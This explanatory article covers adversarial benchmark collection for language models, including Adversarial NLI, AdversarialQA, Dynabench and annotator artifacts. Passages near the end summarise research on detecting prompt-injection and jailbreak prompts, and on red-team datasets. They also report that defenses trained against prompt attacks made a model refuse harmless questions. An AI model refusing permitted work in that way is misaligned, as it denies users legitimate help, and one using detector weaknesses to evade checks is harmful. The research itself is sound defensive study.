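The table below gives each model's accuracy on the three adversarial test sets and on two ordinary ones. Random guessing would score 33%. An asterisk marks the kind of model that annotators were attacking when they wrote that test. The results are from 2020, and newer models have long surpassed BERT and RoBERTa. By 2024, the best models that Madaan and colleagues tested scored close to 70% on round 3's development set.

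| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
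| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and rounds 1–2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and rounds 1–3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's score by 26 points on round 1, 24 on round 2 and 22 on round 3. RoBERTa's scores on SNLI and MultiNLI didn't drop, while BERT lost about a point on MultiNLI. Dinan and colleagues saw a larger drop, with their adversarially trained classifier doing several points worse on the original Wikipedia comments. Nie and colleagues kept all the ordinary data in the training mix and repeated the adversarial examples so that the much larger ordinary datasets didn't outweigh them.

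More training data often improves a model whatever the data is, so Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. In one comparison, they replaced about 163,000 of the full set of 943,000 ordinary examples with adversarial ones. RoBERTa's development scores rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% on round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% on round 3. Its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most 0.1 points. A smaller version of the experiment gave similar gains on the adversarial sets, while scores on the ordinary sets rose or fell by half a point or less.

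The paper concludes that the adversarial data improves performance "including on SNLI and MNLI" and is more data-efficient. The first claim is a stretch, because a 0.1-point change is effectively a tie. The second rests partly on a RoBERTa model trained only on the adversarial data, which scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about the same as BERT trained on nearly six times as much ordinary data. But RoBERTa is a better model than BERT, and it scored 90.8% when trained on ordinary data. A fair test of data efficiency would include RoBERTa trained on only 163,000 ordinary examples, which the paper doesn't report.

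The gains on the adversarial tests are large, but they may not come from having a model in the loop. Only 14% of SNLI's premises, which are photo captions, are longer than 20 words, while nearly all of the passages in *Adversarial NLI* are. A model trained on long Wikipedia passages has an advantage on a test made of similar passages, whether or not the writers were trying to fool a model. To separate the effect of the passages from the effect of the adversarial writing, Nie and colleagues would have needed other annotators to write ordinary hypotheses for the same passages.

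One experiment compared confirmed model errors with an equal number of unverified examples. The confirmed errors were much better training data, especially in later rounds, where models trained on the unverified examples scored no better than chance. But the unverified examples were the ones that the model got right, so the two groups differed in difficulty as well as in checking. The experiment shows that the model learned more from successful attacks than from failed ones, but not how much of the difference comes from cleaner labels.

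The project's best evidence on robustness beyond its own data comes from tests that other researchers built. One was the hard part of SNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues separated out. The others were "stress tests", sets of sentences constructed by rule, each targeting one weakness. Nie and colleagues tuned their models on each test's development set before testing them. The figures below are for RoBERTa. All the stress tests except numerical reasoning use the version built from MultiNLI's matched section, which covers the same genres as MultiNLI's training data.

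| Test | Without adversarial data | With adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hard part | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The 18-point gain on numerical reasoning makes sense, since annotators in the first two rounds relied heavily on dates and quantities. The antonym score rose by about four points, and no other score changed by more than half a point. The paper also lists negation and word overlap among the tests that particularly benefit, but this comparison doesn't support that.

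### Do more rounds make a model more robust?

Nie and colleagues write that "training on more rounds improves robustness." When Meta AI (2020) announced the dataset, it added that the examples get harder with each round and are "consequently more valuable for training."

In the table, RoBERTa trained on rounds 1 and 2 gets 20.4% on round 3, well below random guessing and slightly below the 22.1% it gets with no adversarial training. This is an obvious objection to the idea that two rounds of attacks made the model robust.

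The 20.4% score is low mostly by design, like the zeros for the attacked models in earlier tests. It is above zero only because each example had to fool one randomly chosen copy of the model, and other copies sometimes get it right. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often the model fails in general, but it does show that people could still find plenty of failures after two rounds.

The more informative figure is 22.1%, the accuracy of the original RoBERTa on round 3 examples that fooled its successor. Most of the failures that people found in round 3 were therefore old ones that two rounds of training had not fixed. If that training had mostly replaced old weaknesses with new ones, the original model, which never saw the data from those rounds, should have done fairly well on these examples. In the offensive-message project, by contrast, retraining may have replaced some weaknesses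 with new ones.

BERT offers a somewhat fairer test of whether early rounds prepare a model for later ones, because the writers in round 3 weren't trying to fool it. BERT gained far more from a round's own data than from earlier rounds. Training on rounds 1 and 2 raised its round 3 score from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is chance, and adding round 3's training data raised it to 46.1%. On round 2, BERT gained about four points from round 1's data and another 13 from round 2's own. This comparison still somewhat understates the value of the early rounds, because BERT and RoBERTa share some weaknesses and the test excludes everything that RoBERTa had learned to handle.

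Training on data from later rounds improved models' scores on earlier rounds' tests. Round 2's examples raised BERT's score on the round 1 test from 44.2% to 57.3%, and round 3's raised RoBERTa's score on the round 2 test from 44.3% to 48.9%. Later rounds were also bigger, but when Nie and colleagues cut the rounds to equal sizes, they still found the later data more useful per example, which supports Meta AI's claim about the value of later examples.

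It's less clear what the models learned. The table below compares RoBERTa with the hypothesis-only version that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data.

| RoBERTa, all training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

In round 1, the model that reads the passage scores 24 points higher than the one that doesn't. In rounds 2 and 3, the gaps are 2.6 and 1.6 points, which could be chance on tests of this size. RoBERTa's improvement on round 3, from 22% to 44%, is therefore weak evidence of better reading, because nearly all of it could come from habits in how annotators phrased their sentences. The small gaps don't prove that the full model ignores the passage, since the two models may be getting different examples right.

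Nie and colleagues argue that the training data can't be at fault, because a model trained on it alone does well on MultiNLI. They conclude that the tests are too hard for the models of the time. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the training data, but it doesn't make the gains on rounds 2 and 3 evidence of robustness.

High scores on these tests are also hard to interpret because, as Bowman and Dahl point out, when a test consists of one model's failures, another model can score better just by making different mistakes, which are mostly missing from the test. XLNet, trained on the same data as RoBERTa, got 48.3% on round 3 against RoBERTa's 44.4%, even though RoBERTa was better on round 1, SNLI and MultiNLI. Annotators hadn't been attacking XLNet, so it may have scored higher without being any better at the kind of inference that round 3 requires.

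The fooling rates measure robustness against new attackers. In a 2020 talk, Nie and colleagues summarized them as "Error rate halved with 3 rounds". On Wikipedia passages, the only source that all three rounds share, the unverified rate halved, from 29.68% to 14.79%. The verified rate fell by more than half, from 18.33% to 8.07% and then to 6.92%.

Most of the drop came between rounds 1 and 2, when several things changed at once. Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa and added FEVER and the first round's data to the training set. RoBERTa with only ordinary training got 47.6% of round 1's test right, so the better model probably explains a good part of the improvement. Between rounds 2 and 3, the kind of model stayed the same and the main addition was 45,460 adversarial examples. The verified rate on Wikipedia passages fell by about a seventh, which is a real improvement against people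 who were free to try anything, but a modest one for so much data. On the new kinds of text in round 3, the verified rate works out to about 9%, so the model was easier to fool on those than on Wikipedia passages.

The fooling rate could also fall because annotators get tired or bored. Wallace and colleagues later ran 20 rounds against both a fixed model and a retrained one, and the rate fell only for the retrained model, which makes that explanation less likely.

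There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that more rounds will keep reducing error. Shirali and colleagues assume perfect labels, attackers who find every kind of error, and training that always leaves a small error rate *ε*. Three rounds can then reduce the error to the order of *ε*², provided that the three models vote and the starting data resembles the real task. If *ε* is 10%, that is roughly 1%. They can't guarantee further progress after that, because a model that has to fit an ever wider mix of failures can forget what it used to get right. Nie and colleagues stopped at three rounds and didn't have the models from different rounds vote, so their results can't confirm or refute this.

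*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a fourth round, run on a new web platform built for this kind of collection. Annotators tried to fool two models with different architectures, so that the new data wouldn't target only RoBERTa's weaknesses.

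## What traces do the attacked model and the annotators leave in the data?

Collecting a fourth round against two different models only makes sense if examples written against one model carry some trace of it. Adversarial data can carry three kinds of trace. The first comes from the attacked model, whose weaknesses affect which attempts succeed. The second comes from the annotators' habits of phrasing, which also appear in ordinary data collection. The third comes from bonuses for each success, which encourage annotators to reuse a trick that works. These traces can look alike in a finished dataset. If it is full of questions about dates, the model may be bad at dates, a few prolific annotators may like writing about them, or someone may have found a date trick on the first day and kept using it.

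### The same task against three models

For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues ran the same question-writing task three times, each time with a different model for annotators to fool. The weakest was BiDAF, an older neural network without the large-scale pretraining that BERT and RoBERTa had. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, where BiDAF's F1 was 77.5, BERT's 90.3 and RoBERTa's 93.6. Every run used the same 40% F1 threshold for a win. Annotators beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. Each run produced 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions, and the three sets together are known as AdversarialQA.

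The questions in all three sets share some features. In a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, 57% had an answer that the passage states nearly word for word, compared with 8% in the BiDAF set. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Annotators also asked fewer "when" questions, much as the workers in Kaushik and colleagues' trial did.

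Other features are specific to one attacked model. Comparisons made up 11% of the sampled questions written against BiDAF, but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. BiDAF seems to be especially bad at comparisons. On DROP, a dataset where 60% of the sampled questions involve a comparison, it scored 8.6, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4 after the same training. Annotators presumably noticed that comparisons fooled BiDAF but worked less well on the other models.

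Part of the trace comes from chance in training. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with a different random start. The original BERT got none of its test questions exactly right, but retrained copies got 18.9% of them. The figure was 16.1% for RoBERTa and 11.6% for BiDAF. So up to about a fifth of the questions fooled the original model only because of the random start of its training run.

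### Does data written against one model help another?

The researchers then trained each model on each set. They also trained each one on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages can explain the differences. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over ten runs. Natural Questions consists of real questions from Google users. DROP's writers had also worked against a BiDAF model.

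| Model | Trained on | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 38.7 |
| BiDAF | BiDAF set | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 28.7 |
| BiDAF | BERT set | 19.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 28.3 |
| BiDAF | RoBERTa set | 20.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
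| BERT | BiDAF set | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| BERT | BERT set | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT | RoBERTa set | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

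RoBERTa learned almost as much from questions written against the much weaker BiDAF as from questions written against itself. On test questions written against RoBERTa, training on the RoBERTa set raised its score from 22.1 to 41.0, and training on the BiDAF set raised it to 39.9, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. So most of what RoBERTa learned from the RoBERTa set isn't specific to RoBERTa, and adversarial data can stay useful for training after the attacked model is obsolete. It stays useful for less time as a test, since RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the BiDAF test after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, not far below a human checker's 78.5.

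Scores on ordinary questions fell as the attacked model got stronger. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD after training on ordinary data, and 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on the sets written against progressively stronger models. On Natural Questions, training on the BiDAF set gave a better score than training on SQuAD data (66.9 against 62.8), but training on the RoBERTa set gave a slightly worse one. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that writers move further from the questions people normally ask when the model is stronger. Bad questions may also contribute a little. In the validation and test portions, the share of questions for which none of three checkers matched the annotator's answer rose from 12% for BiDAF to 17% for RoBERTa, and nobody removed such questions individually from the training data.

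Unlike the other models, BiDAF did not benefit from training on the examples written to fool it. After this training it scored 11.6 on the matching test, lower than when it was trained on SQuAD data, and its SQuAD score fell by 33 points. Annotators can find a model's weaknesses without producing data that the model can learn from.

Adding the full SQuAD training set removed most of the damage. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD whichever adversarial set it also trained on, compared with 86.3 when it trained on SQuAD alone. The RoBERTa set also became the best of the three for the hardest test, scoring 45.9 against 42.4 for the BiDAF set. The skew towards one model's weaknesses seems to hurt mainly when a model trains only on the skewed data.

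### The attacked model keeps a handicap

Even after training on all the data, RoBERTa did relatively badly on the questions written against it. It scored about three points higher than BERT on the BiDAF and BERT tests but lower on the RoBERTa test, 52.7 to 54.2.

*Adversarial NLI* shows the same thing more strongly. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same mix of ordinary data and data from all three rounds. On round 1, where annotators had attacked BERT, RoBERTa scored 73.8% and BERT scored 57.4%. On rounds 2 and 3, where annotators had attacked RoBERTa, RoBERTa led by less than one percentage point.

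Nie and colleagues report that RoBERTa scored below both BERT and XLNet on rounds 2 and 3, where it was the attacked model. The comparison with BERT is fair enough, since BERT had trained only on earlier rounds and still beat the attacked RoBERTa models by 13 points on both. But XLNet had trained on the rounds being compared. Its lead over a RoBERTa with the same training was two points on round 2 and four on round 3.

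The RoBERTa "ensemble" in rounds 2 and 3 was meant to limit this handicap by using a randomly chosen copy of the model for each turn. This is a fairly weak filter, because a sentence that fools only one copy in five still succeeds a fifth of the time. A rule requiring a sentence to fool every copy would always reject it.

Neither rule helps with weaknesses that all the copies share. BERT's lead over the attacked ensembles suggests that many of these weaknesses remained. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the predictions of RoBERTa models from the second and third rounds, and suggested putting more diverse sets of models in the loop. Round 4 moved toward this by using two architectures.

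### When a model picks the data by itself

Active learning has a similar problem, without the complication of human writers. One model selects the examples for people to label, and a different model may later train on them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested the effect of this change of model in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*.

One study tested three kinds of model on four text classification datasets. Each model started with a small random sample from a pool of texts, then repeatedly picked more, for example the texts it was least certain about. The researchers then trained every model on every model's picks and compared the results with training on a random sample of the same size. Models beat random sampling in 60.9% of comparisons when trained on their own picks, but in only 37.5% when trained on another model's.

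In one typical case, models were trained on a fifth of the pool to classify statements as objective or subjective. An LSTM, a type of neural network, got 86.7% right when trained on random examples and 87.6% when trained on examples it had selected itself. When trained on examples another network had selected, it got 85.8%, which was worse than with random examples.

The exception was named-entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations, where data selected by another model consistently beat random data. This may not hold for newer models. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that BERT and ELECTRA, which are similar in size, can't be used interchangeably to select data for CoNLL-2003, one of the two named-entity datasets that Lowell and colleagues used.

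On SQuAD questions, BERT and RoBERTa both did best when trained with the questions written against BiDAF and worst with those written against RoBERTa, so the strength of the attacked model mattered more than whether it matched the model in training. One plausible reason this differs from model-selected data is that a model selecting data can only change the mix of existing examples. Human writers add things that were rare in SQuAD, such as paraphrase and inference across sentences, and any model capable of learning these can benefit.

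### Can a model recognise the writer?

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for the habits of individual writers in three crowdsourced datasets. None of the three was written to fool a model, but the concern also applies to adversarial projects, which tend to rely on a limited pool of good annotators. For one of the datasets, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

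Giving a BERT model each writer's ID along with the question raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, which could be chance. BERT was also trained to guess who had written an example. Its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, but it did much worse on MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

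They also tested models on examples from writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped for about half the groups.

A drop like that could mean that the model had learned writers' habits, or just that the unseen writers wrote harder questions. Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. Adding these examples should help much more if the problem is an unfamiliar style than if the questions are just hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and hardly at all on MultiNLI. So style was the problem in the two smaller datasets, and difficulty probably explains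 most of the variation in MultiNLI.

### Annotators who appear only in the test set

Geva and colleagues recommended using different people for training and test data. Nie and colleagues did this for part of *Adversarial NLI*, keeping some annotators' work out of the training set entirely. They report "negligible differences" between these annotators' examples and the full test set, and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing style.

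Their own numbers are less reassuring. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy as they added each round to its training data.

| Training data | Full test set | Test-only annotators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and FEVER | 32.8 | 33.7 | −0.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 35.8 | 36.8 | −1.0 |
| Plus rounds 1–2 | 43.7 | 41.4 | 2.3 |
| Plus rounds 1–3 | 53.7 | 49.7 | 4.0 |

Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa found examples from annotators who appear only in the test set slightly easier than the rest. After three rounds, it scored four points lower on them than on the rest. BERT and XLNet, trained on the same mixture, have gaps of five and three points. Since the gap appears only with training, the examples probably aren't harder in themselves. A different mix of rounds is also unlikely to explain the gap. BERT with ordinary training scores 0% on round 1 and about 29% on the other two, so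 a different mix would change its overall score. But it scores almost the same on the full test (19.8%) as on the test-only annotators' part (19.9%).

More likely, the models did learn something about the people who wrote the training data, but it wasn't most of what they learned. The adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 20.9 points on the full test set and by 16.0 points on examples from annotators who appear only in the test set, so about three-quarters of the gain carried over to new writers. The true share is somewhat lower, because the full test set also includes those new writers' examples.

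This check can only detect habits that differ from one person to another. The test-only annotators had the same interface, instructions and bonus as the other annotators, and attacked the same models. If nearly everyone uses "not" when writing a contradiction, a model that learns this will do just as well on examples from new annotators. The hypothesis-only scores of 43% to 50% suggest that annotators share some habits of this kind. The check also can't reveal the attacked model's trace, because that trace is in both parts of the data.

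A stricter test holds out everything that came from one project. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts, training classifiers to detect the malicious ones from language models' internal activations. The malicious prompts included instructions hidden in emails or web pages and attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot, the share of attacks detected fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

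Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly just by recognizing its source. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Some of that drop must come from kinds of attack that the classifier hadn't seen, rather than from shortcuts. Fomin also found that removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the result, and doesn't claim that those features cause the gap.

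### Repeating what worked last time

An annotator paid for each success has little reason to look for a second weakness while the first one still works. Williams and colleagues expected annotators to explore at first and then settle on the kinds of examples the current model handled worst. They expected retraining to fix that weakness, so that fewer examples in the next round would exploit it. To check for this pattern, a linguist labeled each development example in *Adversarial NLI* with the one or more kinds of reasoning it requires.

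The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's totals for Wikipedia passages across all three rounds and doesn't appear in the paper itself. It is based on only 200 examples, so it could be several points off.

| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | about 40% |
| Basic (such as negation, synonyms, cause and effect) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | about 42% |
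| Reference (who or what a word refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | about 33% |
| Tricky (such as wordplay, word order, implied meaning) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | about 26% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | about 73% |

The fall in numerical examples probably came nearly all from a change in the passages, rather than from annotators abandoning a trick that no longer worked. The big drop came in round 3, when the new passages were introduced. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and fiction rarely does. Only 3.5% of the examples based on fiction needed numbers, while the share on Wikipedia passages hardly changed over the three rounds. Williams and colleagues warn that the type of text has a large effect on their results.

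The shares also don't show how often each kind of attack succeeded. Per 1,000 examples written, confirmed errors fell from 183 in round 1 to 81 in round 2. Based on the shares in the table, successful attacks involving numbers fell from roughly 75 to 31, a steeper drop than the one from 58 to 33 for basic reasoning. It is unclear whether the first round's data fixed the weakness with numbers, because RoBERTa, which handles them better than BERT, replaced it at the same time.

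On Wikipedia passages, the share of examples tagged as relying on outside facts and plausibility rose from 58% to about 73% over the three rounds, the largest increase of any category. This fits with annotators moving on to harder material as the models improved. However, the tags are one linguist's judgement, and a second linguist who marked 200 examples agreed on 92% of the decisions about broad categories like this one and 75% of those about finer ones.

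Repetition is easier to see in red-team conversations, where people can write what they like. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a public collection of such conversations and reports that some participants used templates to repeat one form of attack. Each participant has an arbitrary ID in the collection, so other researchers could run Geva and colleagues' tests on it.

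*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, found that the intensity of the attacks varied greatly from worker to worker. The attacked model also limited the quality of the "good" examples, because workers chose the better of two replies that it produced. In 43% of the conversations that the auditors examined, the choice was between a harmful reply and a less harmful one.

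Repetitive attacks can teach a model to recognise their form but not their intent. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied language models fine-tuned to ignore instructions that an attacker has slipped into a prompt, in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. The training attacks were mostly handcrafted variations on a few patterns, and the malicious instruction often came late in the prompt. Although they weren't written by annotators working against a live model, they were repetitive in the same way.

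Li and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. The fine-tuning raised the model's refusal rate on the second question from 4% to 90%, but on the first only from 0.5% to 6%. The model had apparently learned to treat whatever came second as an attack.

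## Can a test that people keep rewriting replace a fixed test set?

Most language benchmarks are fixed, so every model answers the same questions. Kiela and colleagues thought this had stopped working, partly because models were mastering new tests quickly, so they built Dynabench. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, came out in 2018, and its creators thought that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods." Models saturated it within a year. For its harder successor, SuperGLUE, the organisers asked other researchers for tasks but had to leave most of them out because, according to Bowman and Dahl, BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers on them. By 2021, models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE too.

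The same models still failed on easy examples. Adding one sentence to a passage could make a question-answering system give a wrong answer, and changing a single character could change a classifier's output. Kiela and colleagues attributed much of the gap to artifacts. They also argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in models that people will rely on in critical systems.

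Bowman and Dahl accept most of this diagnosis and add a statistical problem. A few thousand test items are usually enough to distinguish a model with 80% accuracy from one with 81%. Distinguishing 98% from 98.1%, the same relative reduction in errors, takes about a hundred times as many. A nearly solved test therefore can't show which of two good models is better. But they think the remedy is larger, harder and better-checked fixed tests, and that adversarial collection mostly hides the abilities a test should measure.

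### How Dynabench works

Facebook's AI lab launched Dynabench in September 2020. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) says that how easily people can fool a system is a better indicator of its quality than any static benchmark. Eight months later, Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) promised benchmarks that "won't saturate."

A visitor to the website picks a task, writes an example and sees the live model's probabilities almost immediately. An "inspect model" button shows how much each word contributed to the prediction. The rest of the procedure follows *Adversarial NLI*, with written explanations, checks by other people and a new model after each round. The main measure is the verified fooling rate, which Kiela and colleagues call the validated model error rate.

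They started with four tasks in English and reported these figures in 2021.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Verified fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues conclude that language processing is "far from solved". They warn against comparing the tasks with each other because the models and interfaces differ.

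The first two rates probably describe far fewer examples than the table suggests. The three rounds of *Adversarial NLI* supplied 169,265 of the inference examples, with verified rates between 8% and 18%, so the average over all four rounds can't be 33%. The new fourth round had added only 1,029 examples, and 342 confirmed errors among them would give 33.24%. Similarly, *Beat the AI* supplied 36,000 of the questions, and 137 errors among the other 406 would give the question-answering rate of 33.74%.

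The fooling rate for inference appears to have risen from about 9% in round 3 to 33% in round 4. The passages and the models had changed between those rounds. The annotators may have changed too, since Kiela and colleagues wanted to bring in expert linguists and expected them to fool models much more often than crowd workers do. The rise therefore doesn't show that the models got worse. This is a serious weakness in the fooling rate as a measure of progress, and a fixed test doesn't share it.

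The organisers of the other two tasks tried different ways of getting good examples. For sentiment analysis, some workers edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model, and others wrote from scratch. Those who started from a review made substantial edits and produced more varied language. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. In the later rounds, the analysts also made small edits to about half of their entries to reverse the correct label, so that the model couldn't rely on the surrounding words.

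Fooling rates fell over the four hate speech rounds. To confirm that the models had improved, the researchers used HateCheck, a fixed set of diagnostic examples. The final model scored 94%.

### Comparing models when the test changes

Kiela and colleagues thought the main obstacle to wider adoption would be comparing results on a test that keeps changing. They point out that machine translation researchers already cope with this. The field's annual contest uses new texts each time, and nobody treats a score from 2014 as comparable with one from 2016. They also advise keeping old rounds and testing each new model on all of them, plus any good fixed test, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds.

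A test that people keep rewriting only works if somebody can run old models on the new versions. Most leaderboards collect a model's answers, which are useless when the questions change. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an addition to the platform that lets researchers upload the models themselves. The platform then runs every model on the same hardware, on both old and new datasets.

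Dynaboard reports five measures:

- performance on the task, such as accuracy or F1
- speed, in examples per second
- memory use
- "fairness", the share of predictions that stay the same when the software changes "he" to "they", or "James" to "Jamal"
- "robustness", the share that stay the same after typing errors and small paraphrases

It combines these into a single *Dynascore*. Gigabytes and accuracy points have no common unit, so the software estimates an exchange rate. It sorts the models by performance, calculates how much memory changes per point of performance between each neighbouring pair, and averages the results. If the average is half a gigabyte per point, each gigabyte a model saves counts as two points. By default, performance gets half the weight and each of the other measures an eighth, but users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

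The default score can rank a program that ignores its input above a real classifier. On sentiment analysis, a dummy program that always gives the most common label scored 35.9 for performance, while FastText, a simple classifier, scored 53.3. The dummy still finished ahead, with a Dynascore of 57.9 to 57.4, because it scored 100 on both fairness and robustness, since no edit to the input can change its answer. The exchange rates also depend on which models are on the leaderboard, so a model's score can change when somebody uploads a different one.

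Dynabench's official leaderboard didn't count how often people fooled each new model, but Ma and colleagues hoped to add this live fooling rate later. It ranked inference models on SNLI, MultiNLI and the three published rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. More tests could be added, but all of these were fixed, though some began as records of live attacks.

### What became of the platform

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) replaced that work with a short configuration file. A researcher lists the inputs, the outputs and the rule for deciding when the model is wrong, and the software builds the pages for writing and checking examples. An administrator has to approve the task, and its owner has to find and pay the annotators.

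Researchers at Facebook AI and Tecnológico de Monterrey extended the method from text to images. They used Dynabench to build AdVQA, an adversarial dataset for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Free-text answers make it harder to decide whether the model was fooled. Dynatask offers several rules for deciding, including exact match, a threshold for word overlap, and asking the annotator whether the answer was right.

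By 2022 the platform had 24 tasks, 38 rounds of data collection, 5,595 crowd workers and 559,229 examples. It had also started to attract projects that didn't need people to fool models. A translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used only the leaderboard and the evaluation service. In DataPerf, a set of challenges about data quality, participants uploaded training sets, which the platform used to train and score models.

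Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its computer hardware benchmarks. MLCommons set up a working group to develop the platform and announced that it would host DataPerf. A contest for language models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears later also used Dynabench. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), all entries went through Dynabench, which the organisers chose because its leaderboards could stay open after the contest ended.

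MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, the home page of the group now responsible for Dynabench, still presents dynamic collection as its central scientific question. The group's goals include adding three tasks a year and finding "sustainable funding". It is unclear whether many people still write adversarial examples on the platform, but the idea remains influential. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of how researchers build tests for robots and other embodied systems, calls Dynabench "the clearest precedent" for a test that turns a system's failures into new test cases. It also warns that scores from different versions of such a test may not be comparable.

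### When the test targets one model

Bowman and Dahl's main objection is that such a test can leave out skills the attacked model already has. Suppose that reading a Wikipedia paragraph takes ten skills and the model has mastered seven of them. Annotators trying to fool it will mostly write questions about the other three. A later model could be much worse at one of the seven, and its score would hardly drop. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to cover everything the task requires, so that a clear improvement on it predicts an improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task.

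They also worry about incentives. A new model benefits from making different mistakes than the attacked model, so a research team could pretrain it on texts the attacked model never saw, just to make the two models' mistakes differ.

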